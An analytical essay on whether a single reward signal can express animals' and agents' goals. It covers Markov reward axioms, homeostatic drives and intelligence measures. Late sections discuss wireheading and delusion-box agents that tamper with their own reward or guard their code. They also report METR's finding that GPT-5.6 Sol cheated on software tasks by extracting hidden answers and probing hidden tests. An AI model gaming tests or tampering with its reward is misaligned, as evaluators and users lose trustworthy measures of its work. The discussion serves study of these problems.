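Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The preferences also cover lotteries over histories, since an animal is seldom certain what its choice will lead to. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function, one that depends only on the latest step, can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies five axioms. Economists have long used the first four, which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

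Completeness requires that, for any two options, an animal either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference differs from being unable to compare the options. If a mouse is indifferent between a meal in the open and a night in a warm nest, adding a crumb to the meal should tip its choice towards the meal. If it can't compare food with warmth at all, the extra crumb may change nothing.

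Transitivity rules out cycles. If the mouse prefers cheese to seeds and seeds to crumbs, it must prefer cheese to crumbs. Otherwise cheese would need a higher number than seeds, seeds a higher number than crumbs, and crumbs a number at least as high as cheese, which is impossible.

Independence concerns lotteries that share an outcome. Suppose two burrows are each empty half the time, and otherwise one holds cheese and the other holds seeds. Independence requires a mouse that prefers cheese to seeds to also prefer the burrow that may hold cheese, however often the two burrows are equally likely to be empty.

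The mouse prefers cheese to seeds, and seeds to an owl attack. The continuity axiom then requires some chance of an attack, perhaps one in a million, at which the mouse is indifferent between getting seeds for sure and taking a gamble that otherwise brings cheese. A mouse that refused even the smallest extra risk for better food would violate this axiom.

These four axioms guarantee that every whole history has a utility u and that preferences between lotteries follow their average utility. One could define each step's reward as the resulting change in u. But this reward might depend on everything since the animal's birth, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

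The fifth axiom, temporal indifference, removes that dependence. With it, utility takes the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t is a single step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the step's reward, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. Putting the same step before two histories adds the same reward to both and multiplies the gap between their values by γ(t). If cheese is worth 5, a crumb is worth 1 and a step along the corridor has a discount of 0.9, that step reduces the gap from 4 to 3.6. It must also reduce the gap between any other two meals by a tenth.

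A mouse breaks this axiom if it prefers food to water but reverses that preference after eating. Adding a meal to the start of both histories changes the difference in their values from positive to negative, and multiplying by a discount between 0 and 1 can't change the sign.

People's choices often break rules like these. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour used to pursue it, so a person can have a rational goal and pursue it badly. This defence is harder to apply to animals, because a mouse can't report its goals. A biologist who sees a mouse choose inconsistently can't easily tell whether it is making a mistake or has a goal that no reward function could express.

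### Tasks that depend on earlier events

Suppose a mouse goes back and forth between two rooms and can either eat or drink in each. It should eat in one room and drink in the other, but it doesn't matter which room it uses for which. Suppose also that the reward depends only on the room and the action. Let E₁ and W₁ be the rewards for eating and drinking in the first room, and E₂ and W₂ those in the second.

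The two acceptable policies earn E₁ + W₂ and W₁ + E₂. The two unacceptable ones, always eating and always drinking, earn E₁ + E₂ and W₁ + W₂. Both pairs have the same total, so no choice of the four rewards makes both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

This is a version of a counterexample by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer looking for a reward function that makes an agent prefer the right behaviour for some task. The designer might specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues found cases that no Markov reward function can express. Another is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

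Bowling and colleagues trace the two-room problem to the fifth axiom, because the value of eating in one room depends on what the mouse does in the other. The problem disappears if the mouse's state includes whether it last ate or drank. It is then enough to give a reward of 1 for eating after drinking and for drinking after eating.

To estimate how common tasks that no reward function can express are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each small environment they tested, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, reward functions could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to animals' goals, so the share of those goals that a reward function can express could be quite different.

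Another of their results bears more clearly on evolution. Even if some reward function can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. Alice can avoid this problem if she knows exactly where Bob will live, but a species has to pass on reward functions that work wherever its young are born. The state those functions depend on may therefore need to include more of the animal's surroundings or history.

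*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives not just counterexamples but necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markovian reward to express several classes of goals, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive ones.

### A limit on average risk

Adding memory doesn't so easily let one reward number represent a goal that comes with a limit. Suppose a mouse can forage in an open field (strategy A), forage along a hedge (strategy B), or toss a coin to choose between them. It wants as much food as possible, but its average chance of meeting an owl must not exceed 5 per cent.

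| Choice | Average food | Chance of meeting an owl | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, the field | 10 | 10% | No |
| A or B with equal chance | 7 | 5% | Yes |
| Always B, the hedge | 4 | 0% | Yes |

The coin toss is the best choice, because going to the field any more often would break the limit and going any less often would bring in less food. Now suppose that a reward function gives the field an average reward of a and the hedge an average reward of b. A mouse that goes to the field with probability p earns

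p·a + (1 − p)·b

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. If a is greater than b, the mouse should always go to the field, and if b is greater, it should always go to the hedge. If they are equal, every value of p earns the same. So no reward function can make the coin toss the only best choice.

The reward could be the amount of food minus a penalty for each owl. With a penalty of 59, the field is worth 10 − 5.9 = 4.1 and the hedge is worth 4, so the mouse always goes to the field. With a penalty of 61, the field is worth 3.9 and the mouse never goes there. With a penalty of exactly 60, both are worth 4, and the mouse has no reason to prefer the coin toss to visiting the field every time.

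The goal breaks the independence axiom. The mouse prefers the hedge to the field because the field exceeds the limit. Mixing each option equally with the hedge turns the field into the coin toss, with 7 units of food, and leaves the hedge at 4, so the preference reverses. The goal also breaks continuity. It ranks the coin toss above the hedge and the hedge above the field, but adding any extra chance of the field to the coin toss exceeds the limit, so no mixture of the coin toss and the field is exactly as good as the hedge.

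Bowling and colleagues work through a similar example. They credit the challenge to Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), which concerns problems where one reward sets the objective and others restrict what the agent may do. They say Szepesvári showed that such problems can't always be turned into ordinary ones with a single reward.

The foraging example is most convincing for a single trip or for a mouse without memory. A mouse that forages every day and remembers the previous trip could also average 7 units of food and a 5 per cent risk by alternating between the field and the hedge. A reward for food, with a penalty of 100 for visiting the field twice in a row, makes alternating the best policy.

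But whoever writes that reward must already have worked out the answer. If owls became twice as common, the goal would stay the same, but the best mix would fall to one field trip in four and 5.5 units of food, and someone would have to rewrite the reward.

### Separate rewards or a larger state

Vamplew and colleagues argue that agents should receive vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective, partly because weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose that on one trip the mouse can get 10 units of food and no water, 10 units of water and no food, or 4 units of each. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the first two options are worth 10w and 10(1 − w), so at least one is worth 5 or more. The balanced option is always worth 4, so no choice of weights makes it best.

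A drive function, which is not a weighted sum, handles this case correctly. For a mouse that starts 10 units short of both food and water, Keramati and Gutkin's formula, with n at 4 and m at 2, gives a reward of about 41 for either one-sided trip and 91 for the balanced one. The objection does apply to a designer who simply adds weighted rewards. The undermining effect is a different reason to doubt that separate rewards add up in people.

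Vamplew and colleagues' example of lexicographic preferences is harder to answer. A mouse with such preferences would choose the safer of two options, and would consider food only if both were equally safe. This ordering breaks the continuity axiom, and no single number can represent it. Animals probably don't have preferences this strict, though. A mouse that always put safety first would hardly ever leave its nest, and hungry animals do take risks for food.

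They argue that an agent can adapt more flexibly if it receives its rewards separately. They describe a self-driving car whose reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, an agent with a single reward has to learn a new policy under a new reward. An agent that received the four quantities separately could have learned policies for several sets of priorities in advance and could switch immediately.

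Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a specialized case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that learning from a single reward is the special case, since an agent that can handle many rewards can also handle one. Vamplew's group agrees that a single reward is enough for some of the abilities on Silver's list, such as knowledge and imitation.

The reply to these arguments is that one number is enough if hunger, thirst and the rest are part of the state. Eating when hungry and eating when full are then different events with different rewards. The mouse that preferred water after a meal no longer breaks the fifth axiom, because its preference depends on its current state. A car's state could likewise include the price of fuel. Hamidi and Deacon doubt that a single reward is enough for animals, but they agree that having several drives does not by itself refute the reward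 hypothesis.

Including needs in the state gives the animal many more states to learn about. If a mouse can be in 100 places and has ten levels each of hunger, thirst, warmth and tiredness, there are 100 × 10⁴, or one million, states. The mouse can generalize between similar states, but it can't tell from a single reward signal which need an event satisfied.

### Whether drives are limits

Hamidi and Deacon's main objection to a single reward follows from their view of a drive as a minimum requirement. Their example is a goal of gathering food while keeping risk low enough to survive. They point out that the best policy for such a goal may have to be random, such as choosing at random to forage half the time, whereas a single reward can always be maximized by a policy that involves no chance.

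This objection works for a limit on average risk, but a lethal temperature is a limit on what actually happens at each moment. An animal whose body spent half its time at 45°C and half at 29°C would average 37°C, but the time at 45°C would kill it. A single reward can express this kind of limit by giving 1 for each step until any variable leaves its bounds, and 0 from that step on.

The same approach explains the birds that gamble at dusk. If the reward is 1 for having at least 4 units of energy at nightfall and 0 otherwise, a certain 2 units is worth 0 and an even chance of 4 units is worth 0.5. The birds' behaviour is therefore consistent with a single reward. Hamidi and Deacon's argument depends on there being an animal that limits its average risk, and it is unclear whether any animal does.

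Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, because no single scale ranks organisms with different bodies, senses and ways of surviving in different ecological niches. They borrow an example from the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, in which the success of grass does not rule out grasshoppers. Evolution keeps producing new kinds of organism that are good enough to survive, without moving towards one best outcome.

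That may describe evolution well, but completeness in Bowling and colleagues' theorem concerns one agent's preferences among its own possible histories. A grasshopper could rank all its options even though nobody can rank it against grass. A survival test also produces a complete ordering, with all the outcomes the animal survives tied above all the fatal ones.

Hamidi and Deacon say they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms, and their argument is strongest as a claim about where goals come from. If evolution has no ranking of outcomes, there is no overall goal for an animal's reward to approximate. In a simulation, by contrast, fitness is a number the experimenter chose.

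### Learning from one reward or from several

The theorems describe which behaviour is optimal for a given reward, and Abel and colleagues deliberately set aside how an agent learns from that reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared learning from one combined reward with learning from four separate ones.

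Their simulated animal lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place and never running out. It has an internal level for each resource, which starts at 0.5 and has a setpoint of 5. The levels fall by 0.004 per step and rise when the animal stands where the resource is. The animal can see its own four levels and the resources in a 3 by 3 area around it. It has to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

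One agent used a single neural network, which learned by Q-learning from the fall in Keramati and Gutkin's combined drive. The other used four smaller networks, each of which learned from the fall in the drive for one resource. To choose a move, this second agent added the four networks' estimates for each direction and usually took the highest total. For example, if the hunger network estimates 3 for left and 0 for right, the thirst network estimates 0 for left and 2 for right, and the other two networks estimate 0 for both, the totals are 3 and 2, so the agent usually goes left. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and a discount rate of 0.5, which had worked best for the single network.

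The first experiment varied how long the agents made extra random moves at the start of life, from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better the longer this period lasted. The four-network agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network's choices serve as exploration for the others. When hunger determines where the agent goes, for example, the thirst network learns about places it would not have chosen.

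The second experiment fixed one internal level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered, halfway through the animal's life. Across 50 runs of each agent, the four-network agents kept the other three levels stable, while in the single-network agents those levels drifted and showed no clear recovery.

The drive formula probably explains part of that failure. When one level is stuck 15 units above its setpoint, its deviation dominates the combined drive. Suppose another level rises from 2 units below its setpoint to 1 unit below, while the remaining two are at their setpoints. This would earn a reward of 4 − 1 = 3 if no level were stuck. With the stuck level, the combined formula gives about 0.03, so the single network had almost no incentive to look after the other needs. The separate network for the rising level still received 3.

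A single reward based on the sum of the four squared deviations would not have this weakness, because the stuck level would cancel out. The experiment therefore shows that one way of combining drives is fragile, and is weaker evidence against single rewards in general. The four-network agent also still has a common scale of a sort, since the program adds up the networks' estimates. If the thirst network's estimates were ten times as large as the others, thirst would nearly always determine the agent's choice.

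The journal article that followed, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents had advantages in exploration and in changing environments across a variety of simulations. They also continued to regulate themselves well as the number of needs increased. These results support Vamplew and colleagues' claim that separate rewards can make learning easier, at least for needs that an animal can satisfy in different places. The article adds that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

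### Signals in the brain

Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it received, much like the error in temporal-difference learning. Hamidi and Deacon cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that individual dopamine neurons carry different prediction errors, related to particular features of a situation. If the brain used one reward signal, one might expect these neurons to carry roughly the same error. Hamidi and Deacon also cite Weber and colleagues (2025) for evidence that several independent pathways bring reward information from the body to the dopamine system.

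In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues propose a model in which a circuit in the brain's basal ganglia learns a separate value for each type of reward, then combines the values according to the animal's current needs. Suppose a mouse has learned that one place is worth 5 in food and another is worth 4 in water. If it is hungry, it might weight food by 1 and water by 0.2, which makes the places worth 5 and 0.8. If it becomes thirsty and the weights swap, the places are worth 1 and 4, and the mouse goes to the water instead without learning anything new. An animal that stored only one value per place would have to visit both places again to learn their new values.

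Different neurons carrying different signals could still feed into a single number at a later stage. An animal has only one body, so it has to combine hunger and thirst somewhere before it moves. Keramati and Gutkin's theory combines them in the reward, Millidge and colleagues' model in the learned values, and Dulberg and colleagues' agents in the estimates for each action. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes those agents as collections of independent sub-agents that compete when the animal selects an action.

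The variety among dopamine neurons counts against the simplest version of the first account, in which every neuron receives the same reward signal, but it does little to show which of the other two accounts is right. In the virtual zoo experiment, brain activity tracked a single measure of imbalance, but the participants were paid to keep a balance. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that no part of the brain represents economic value at all, so researchers disagree about whether a common scale exists.

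## Scoring an agent by its designer's objective or by its own reward

Even if an agent acts on a single reward signal, however many drives contribute to it, we can score the agent by its designer's objective or by its own internal reward. The two scores are the same if the objective and the internal reward are identical, but if they differ, an agent can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

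Researchers can often leave open whether the reward function is inside the agent or outside it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, judge an agent by the reward it receives and take no position on where the reward function is. Their account of when an agent has finished learning works either way. The location matters much more to someone who wants to use reward to measure intelligence.

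### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent, including animals and machines. After comparing definitions by psychologists and other experts, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

To test this ability, one has to let the agent know what the goal is. Building in a goal would limit the agent to that goal, and many agents, such as dogs, don't understand detailed instructions. Legg and Hutter therefore have the environment send the agent a reward signal, much as a trainer hands out treats. The agent's task is always to collect reward, but each environment can reward something different. Their formula is

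Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the measure favours agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

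In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player earns a reward for correctly guessing how many heads two tossed coins will show. Suppose that only three versions of the game exist, with programs of 3, 3 and 4 bits (real ones would be much longer), and that winning every round gives a total reward of 1.

| Player | Two-headed coins, weight 1/8 | Two-tailed coins, weight 1/8 | Fair coins, weight 1/16 | Υ |
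|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Always guesses two heads | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Learns from the results | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.256 |

The learner loses a few rounds while it works out which coins are in play, but it does reasonably well in all three games. By contrast, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low Υ, because it excels in one complex environment and fails in nearly all the others.

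AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and no program can compute K exactly, so Υ can't be used directly as a test. Legg and Veness (2011) later tried to turn it into a practical one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

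### Agents that ignore the test's reward

In this framework, the reward is part of the test environment and the tester chooses what earns it. The agent's inner workings affect the score only through its actions. Υ is therefore a good guide to ability if the agent is trying to collect the tester's reward.

A player could study the coins as closely as the learner does but prefer to lose. It would guess one head when the coins are two-headed or two-tailed, and two heads when they are fair. If it made no mistakes, it would score 0.016, half as much as the player that always guesses one head and learns nothing. Legg and Hutter were aware of such cases, and they describe a random agent as the least intelligent only among agents that aren't trying to do badly.

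Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allowed environments to also give negative rewards as punishment. Every environment then has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. If the programming language describes both with programs of equal length, they have equal weight in an agent's score. An agent that ignores reward acts the same way in both, so it gains in one exactly what it loses in the other and scores 0. An agent that seeks punishment as skillfully as another seeks reward gets the exact negative of the other's score.

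Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value of the score, which would rate these two opposites as equally intelligent. But an agent that ignored the reward because it was mapping its surroundings would still score 0. According to *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, an agent's low score on someone else's goal may reveal little about its ability.

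Legg and Hutter discuss a related objection, that human reward arises inside the person, like the pain of touching something hot. They agree that a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent. For simplicity, they treat this system as part of the environment, as Singh and colleagues do with the critic in their revised diagram. A tester can replace the goal system in a computer program but not in an animal. Testers usually offer animals food, so a rat may score badly because it isn't hungry.

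They also exclude agents that have complete control over their own reward, a situation they compare to taking drugs.

### Four mice and two scores

The corridor mouse shows how much the two measures can differ. As before, an observer gives 1 point for the crumb and 5 for the cheese. Each mouse lives for 100 runs and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The four mice below have different critics. The first three happen to end their first run at the crumb. The fourth has a button on its starting square that makes its critic send a reward of 5 and ends the run, and it happens to press the button first.

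| Mouse | What its critic rewards | Observer's points (most possible: 500) | Reward received (most possible: 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1 for the crumb, 5 for the cheese | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty | −1 for the crumb, 5 for the cheese | 496 | 494 |
| Constant | 5 at the end of every run, whatever the mouse eats | 100 | 500 |
| Button | 1 for the crumb, 5 for the cheese, 5 for pressing the button | 0 | 500 |

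The observer would rate the penalty mouse highest and the button mouse lowest. Measured by their own rewards, the constant mouse and the button mouse both get 100 per cent of the maximum possible, while the objective mouse gets 20 per cent. Yet the objective mouse and the constant mouse behave identically, turning left and eating the crumb on all 100 runs. A programmer could therefore raise the objective mouse's score from 20 to 100 per cent by rewriting its critic, without changing its behaviour.

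The objective mouse pursues exactly what the observer wants but scores badly on both measures, as did the agent given the designer's objective in Sorg and colleagues' Foraging world.

For the button mouse, "its own reward" is ambiguous. The mouse received 500, but it ate nothing, so it earned 0 under the rule its critic was supposed to apply. Sutton's reward hypothesis refers to the signal the agent receives, which makes this mouse a perfect maximizer. The observer, however, can see that the mouse ate nothing. Bowling and colleagues allow for this difference in what the two can observe. In their account of objective goals, the designer has a separate stream of observations and may see more than the agent does.

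Scoring an agent by an outside objective also has faults, even when the objective comes from evolution. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

### Agents that can alter their own input

The button is a crude version of the delusion box that Ring and Orseau (2011) describe in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to show anything. Ring and Orseau considered how four variants of AIXI would use it.

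The first variant seeks reward, which is at most 1 per step. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent can't earn more than 1 per step even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

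P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

Success in the real task delays an agent's switch to the box but does not prevent it. An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step without the box starts using it by the time it is 67 per cent sure the box exists. One that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91 per cent sure.

A goal-seeking agent, which succeeds when its observations show that it has reached a particular goal, would program the box to show those observations. A prediction-seeking agent, which wants to predict its next input, would have the box produce something monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid relying on the box, because it gains by ruling out possible worlds and can't learn about the world from observations it made itself.

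Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because with the box set to 1, only a change to its code can lower its reward. Such an agent might need considerable skill to avoid threats, so a constant maximum reward doesn't necessarily make an agent as idle as a mouse whose critic rewards it for lying still.

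Ring and Orseau's arguments concern idealized agents, and they present them as informal statements backed by proofs where possible. Metoyer's much simpler agents did something similar in practice with their reset button. Ring and Orseau write that, from its own perspective, the reward-seeking agent is "just doing its job", though it probably fails at the task its designers wanted. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Such an agent would have no incentive to use the box, but its aim would still differ from that of a designer who wanted cheese.

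*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its input. A mouse that understood the box would then get no utility from a picture of cheese. This requires an accurate model, but the paper notes that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as misjudging what ordinary objects do. To score such an agent by its own standard, an evaluator would have to examine its model, since its input would no longer contain the score.

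### Possible repairs

Υ averages over many assigned goals, which keeps one easy or eccentric goal from determining the result. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward. Every agent does equally well there, so the environment adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the ranking.

Someone still has to decide how much each goal counts. In Υ, the weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose a language could describe the two-headed game in 1 bit but needed 5 bits for the two-tailed game and 4 for the fair one. The player that always guesses two heads would then score 0.516 and the learner 0.509, which reverses their order. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a badly chosen language can bring AIXI's score as close as one likes to the minimum, and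 that any policy a computer could carry out scores close to the maximum under some language.

Their proof uses strange languages. In one, the agent gives a high probability to a world where any departure from a certain policy brings zero reward forever. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly capable agents, and the proof doesn't rule that out. Alexander and Hutter think this dependence on language could be useful, since a language that makes chess easy to describe would give a measure of chess ability. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights given to them. No choice of weights helps in scoring an agent that has no interest in assigned goals.

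An evaluator could instead keep the agent's own reward and adjust for how easy that reward is to earn. In the corridor, a mouse that moves at random reaches the cheese on a quarter of its runs and averages 2 points per run, or 200 in a lifetime. The objective mouse therefore did worse than chance. The constant mouse would get no credit, because random movement would have earned it the same 500. But the button mouse would still look perfect, because random movement would find the button only some of the time.

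Legg and Hutter describe a more demanding notion of difficulty, under which a problem is hard if even its simplest good solution is complex. Pressing a button on the starting square is simple, so the button mouse would now get little credit, while an agent that had to break into a well-defended computer to raise its own reward would get a lot. That seems right for a measure of ability, but it gives more elaborate tampering a higher score. The adjustment would also underrate a capable agent with an easy goal.

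If nobody knows an agent's goal, one might try to infer it from behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a formal method. For each possible utility function and each level of success, it considers policies that reach that level but are otherwise as random as possible. An agent counts as goal-directed to the extent that such policies predict its choices. The evaluator can test whether cheese matters to a mouse without first deciding whether the mouse likes or dislikes it.

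The table shows why this is difficult. The objective mouse and the constant mouse both go left on every run, so an observer might infer that both like crumbs. The objective mouse would then seem completely successful, although its critic gives five times as much reward for cheese as for crumbs. Behaviour that looks like failure can always be interpreted as the successful pursuit of some other goal, so an evaluator who allows goals as specific as "turn left at this square" would score every agent as perfect.

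More varied tests help tell the two mice apart. If an experimenter let both mice try each food several times from close by, the objective mouse would come to prefer cheese, while the constant mouse would have no reason to. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, however, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals in an agent's internal states. This seems too strong for the simulated mice, because a programmer can read their critics. It is more plausible for a large neural network, which has no such list of rewards.

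### Cheating on a software test

Evaluators can give language models goals in words, which makes it practical to test one model on many tasks. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, uses a set of software tasks to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

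In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts.

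| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Some of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR thought the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

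The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, however, comes from the scoring rule. The model could pass the automatic check without doing the task as METR intended, much as the button mouse could earn reward without eating. Counting cheating as failure treats a clever exploit the same as making no progress, while counting it as success credits the model with software work it didn't do. A company that wants to delegate a week of programming should care more about the lower figure, although that figure depends on METR having caught the cheating. Someone worried about models getting around restrictions has reason to study the exploits.

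METR did not score the model by its own reward in any of these figures. It tested a finished model that was no longer learning from a reward signal, and it focused on capabilities, not alignment. It also believes that the prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had a lasting aim of getting high scores, a habit that its training had rewarded, or a loose understanding of what the tasks allowed. Any of these could have led to the same attempts and therefore the same three estimates.

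## Whether the origin of reward strengthens or weakens reward maximization as a definition of intelligence

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why animals and machines have abilities such as perception and language. Its explanation easily becomes a definition of intelligence, in which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it maximizes its reward. The source of the reward affects the explanation and the definition differently.

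### What the hypothesis assumes about the source of reward

Silver and colleagues accept that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for example by giving a program a reward for every grammatical sentence. They make the stronger claim that an agent pursuing some practical goal in a complicated world should pick up language along the way, without anyone rewarding it for grammar. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go. Its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

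"Reward is enough" suggests that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. Suppose, for example, that an agent receives 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it may need to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, quarry stone and set up a company.

Silver and colleagues describe natural selection, at an abstract level, as maximizing fitness. Selection may explain a newborn baby's brain, and learning from an intrinsic reward that serves fitness may explain how it develops into an adult's. They also allow for innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

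In a footnote, "Reward is enough" adds that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal if it serves that goal. The footnote cites the 2010 article on optimal rewards. Singh co-wrote both papers, so at least one person who knows both lines of work well finds them compatible. But the footnote is a single sentence, and the paper doesn't discuss what follows from it.

### Why the origin of reward might strengthen the hypothesis

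The hypothesis requires only that an agent maximize some reward. A mouse whose critic evolved still learns to accumulate the reward that critic gives it. Placing the critic inside the animal also answers the objection that nobody hands out rewards in the wild.

Curiosity can be one of the rewards an agent maximizes. Harlow's monkeys, which worked at puzzles without food, would look like a counterexample to reward maximization if food were the only reward. In the Boxes experiment, the search over reward functions found a reward for opening empty boxes, and the agent pursued it with the same learning rule it used for the reward for eating.

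The search for a good reward function is also a maximization, so the same principle seems to apply both within a lifetime and across generations.

The argument from built-in reward is correct but proves little, because it applies equally to a mouse whose critic rewards it for lying still. The argument from curiosity is better, since the optimal reward problem predicts that limited agents in changing worlds will often benefit from curiosity rewards. The argument from the outer search is about a population rather than an agent. Silver and colleagues define an agent as a system that chooses actions based on its past observations and actions, and a population of mice doesn't choose actions in this sense. Even if selection maximizes fitness, this explains where a mouse's reward came from without showing that the mouse's own intelligence consists in maximizing fitness.

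### Why it might weaken the hypothesis

In the Foraging experiment, the agent with the best reward ate nearly 400 times as many worms as the agent rewarded with its fitness. An engineer who read "reward is enough" as advice to use the objective as the reward would have built a worse agent than one that moves at random. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis applies to whatever reward the agent has.

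The origin of reward raises a question about where an agent's competence lies. Both foragers had the same planner, memory and way of modelling the world, and only the weights in their reward functions differed. Potential-based shaping is a more extreme case. If the potentials equal the correct values, a mouse can behave perfectly by taking the step with the highest immediate reward, because the critic that computes the reward supplies all the foresight.

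Bowling and colleagues have a similar worry about describing a goal as a policy. The agent then has little to do except carry out the policy, and they doubt that intelligence involves only this. A reward function that specifies good behaviour in enough detail also leaves the agent little to do except follow it.

Whatever shaped the reward function therefore needs explaining too. Singh and colleagues conclude that the extensive search behind their rewards supports the "essential role" of evolution in making reinforcement learning useful to animals. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that Silver and colleagues already allow for innate knowledge, as in their gazelle example. But they place knowledge inside the agent and reward in the environment, which includes the animal's body. A mouse born with a better reward function therefore faces a different problem and has no additional knowledge.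 If intelligence is defined as reward maximization, the competence that the mouse inherited through its reward function does not count toward its intelligence.

Evolution may also have had to supply more than a reward. The essay *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a bird that learns to sing. Its brain could reward better songs, but the bird also has to decide when to practise and when to look for food. Suppose a poor song earns a reward of 1, a good song 5 and a meal 3. A beginner would always eat instead of practising, and an expert would sing instead of eating. Raising the reward for songs would help the beginner but make the expert's problem worse. A reward that also depended on hunger and skill could in principle solve this, but it might be simpler for the brain to use one signal for learning how to sing and another for deciding when.

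### Whether pebbles and worms really conflict

Silver and colleagues expect the choice of reward to matter little, but it mattered a great deal in the Foraging world. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the pebble example is about which abilities an agent would need to collect a great many pebbles, while the Foraging result is about how well a particular agent does on a fixed objective. An agent could acquire perception, planning and language under many different rewards and still be much better at finding worms under one of them.

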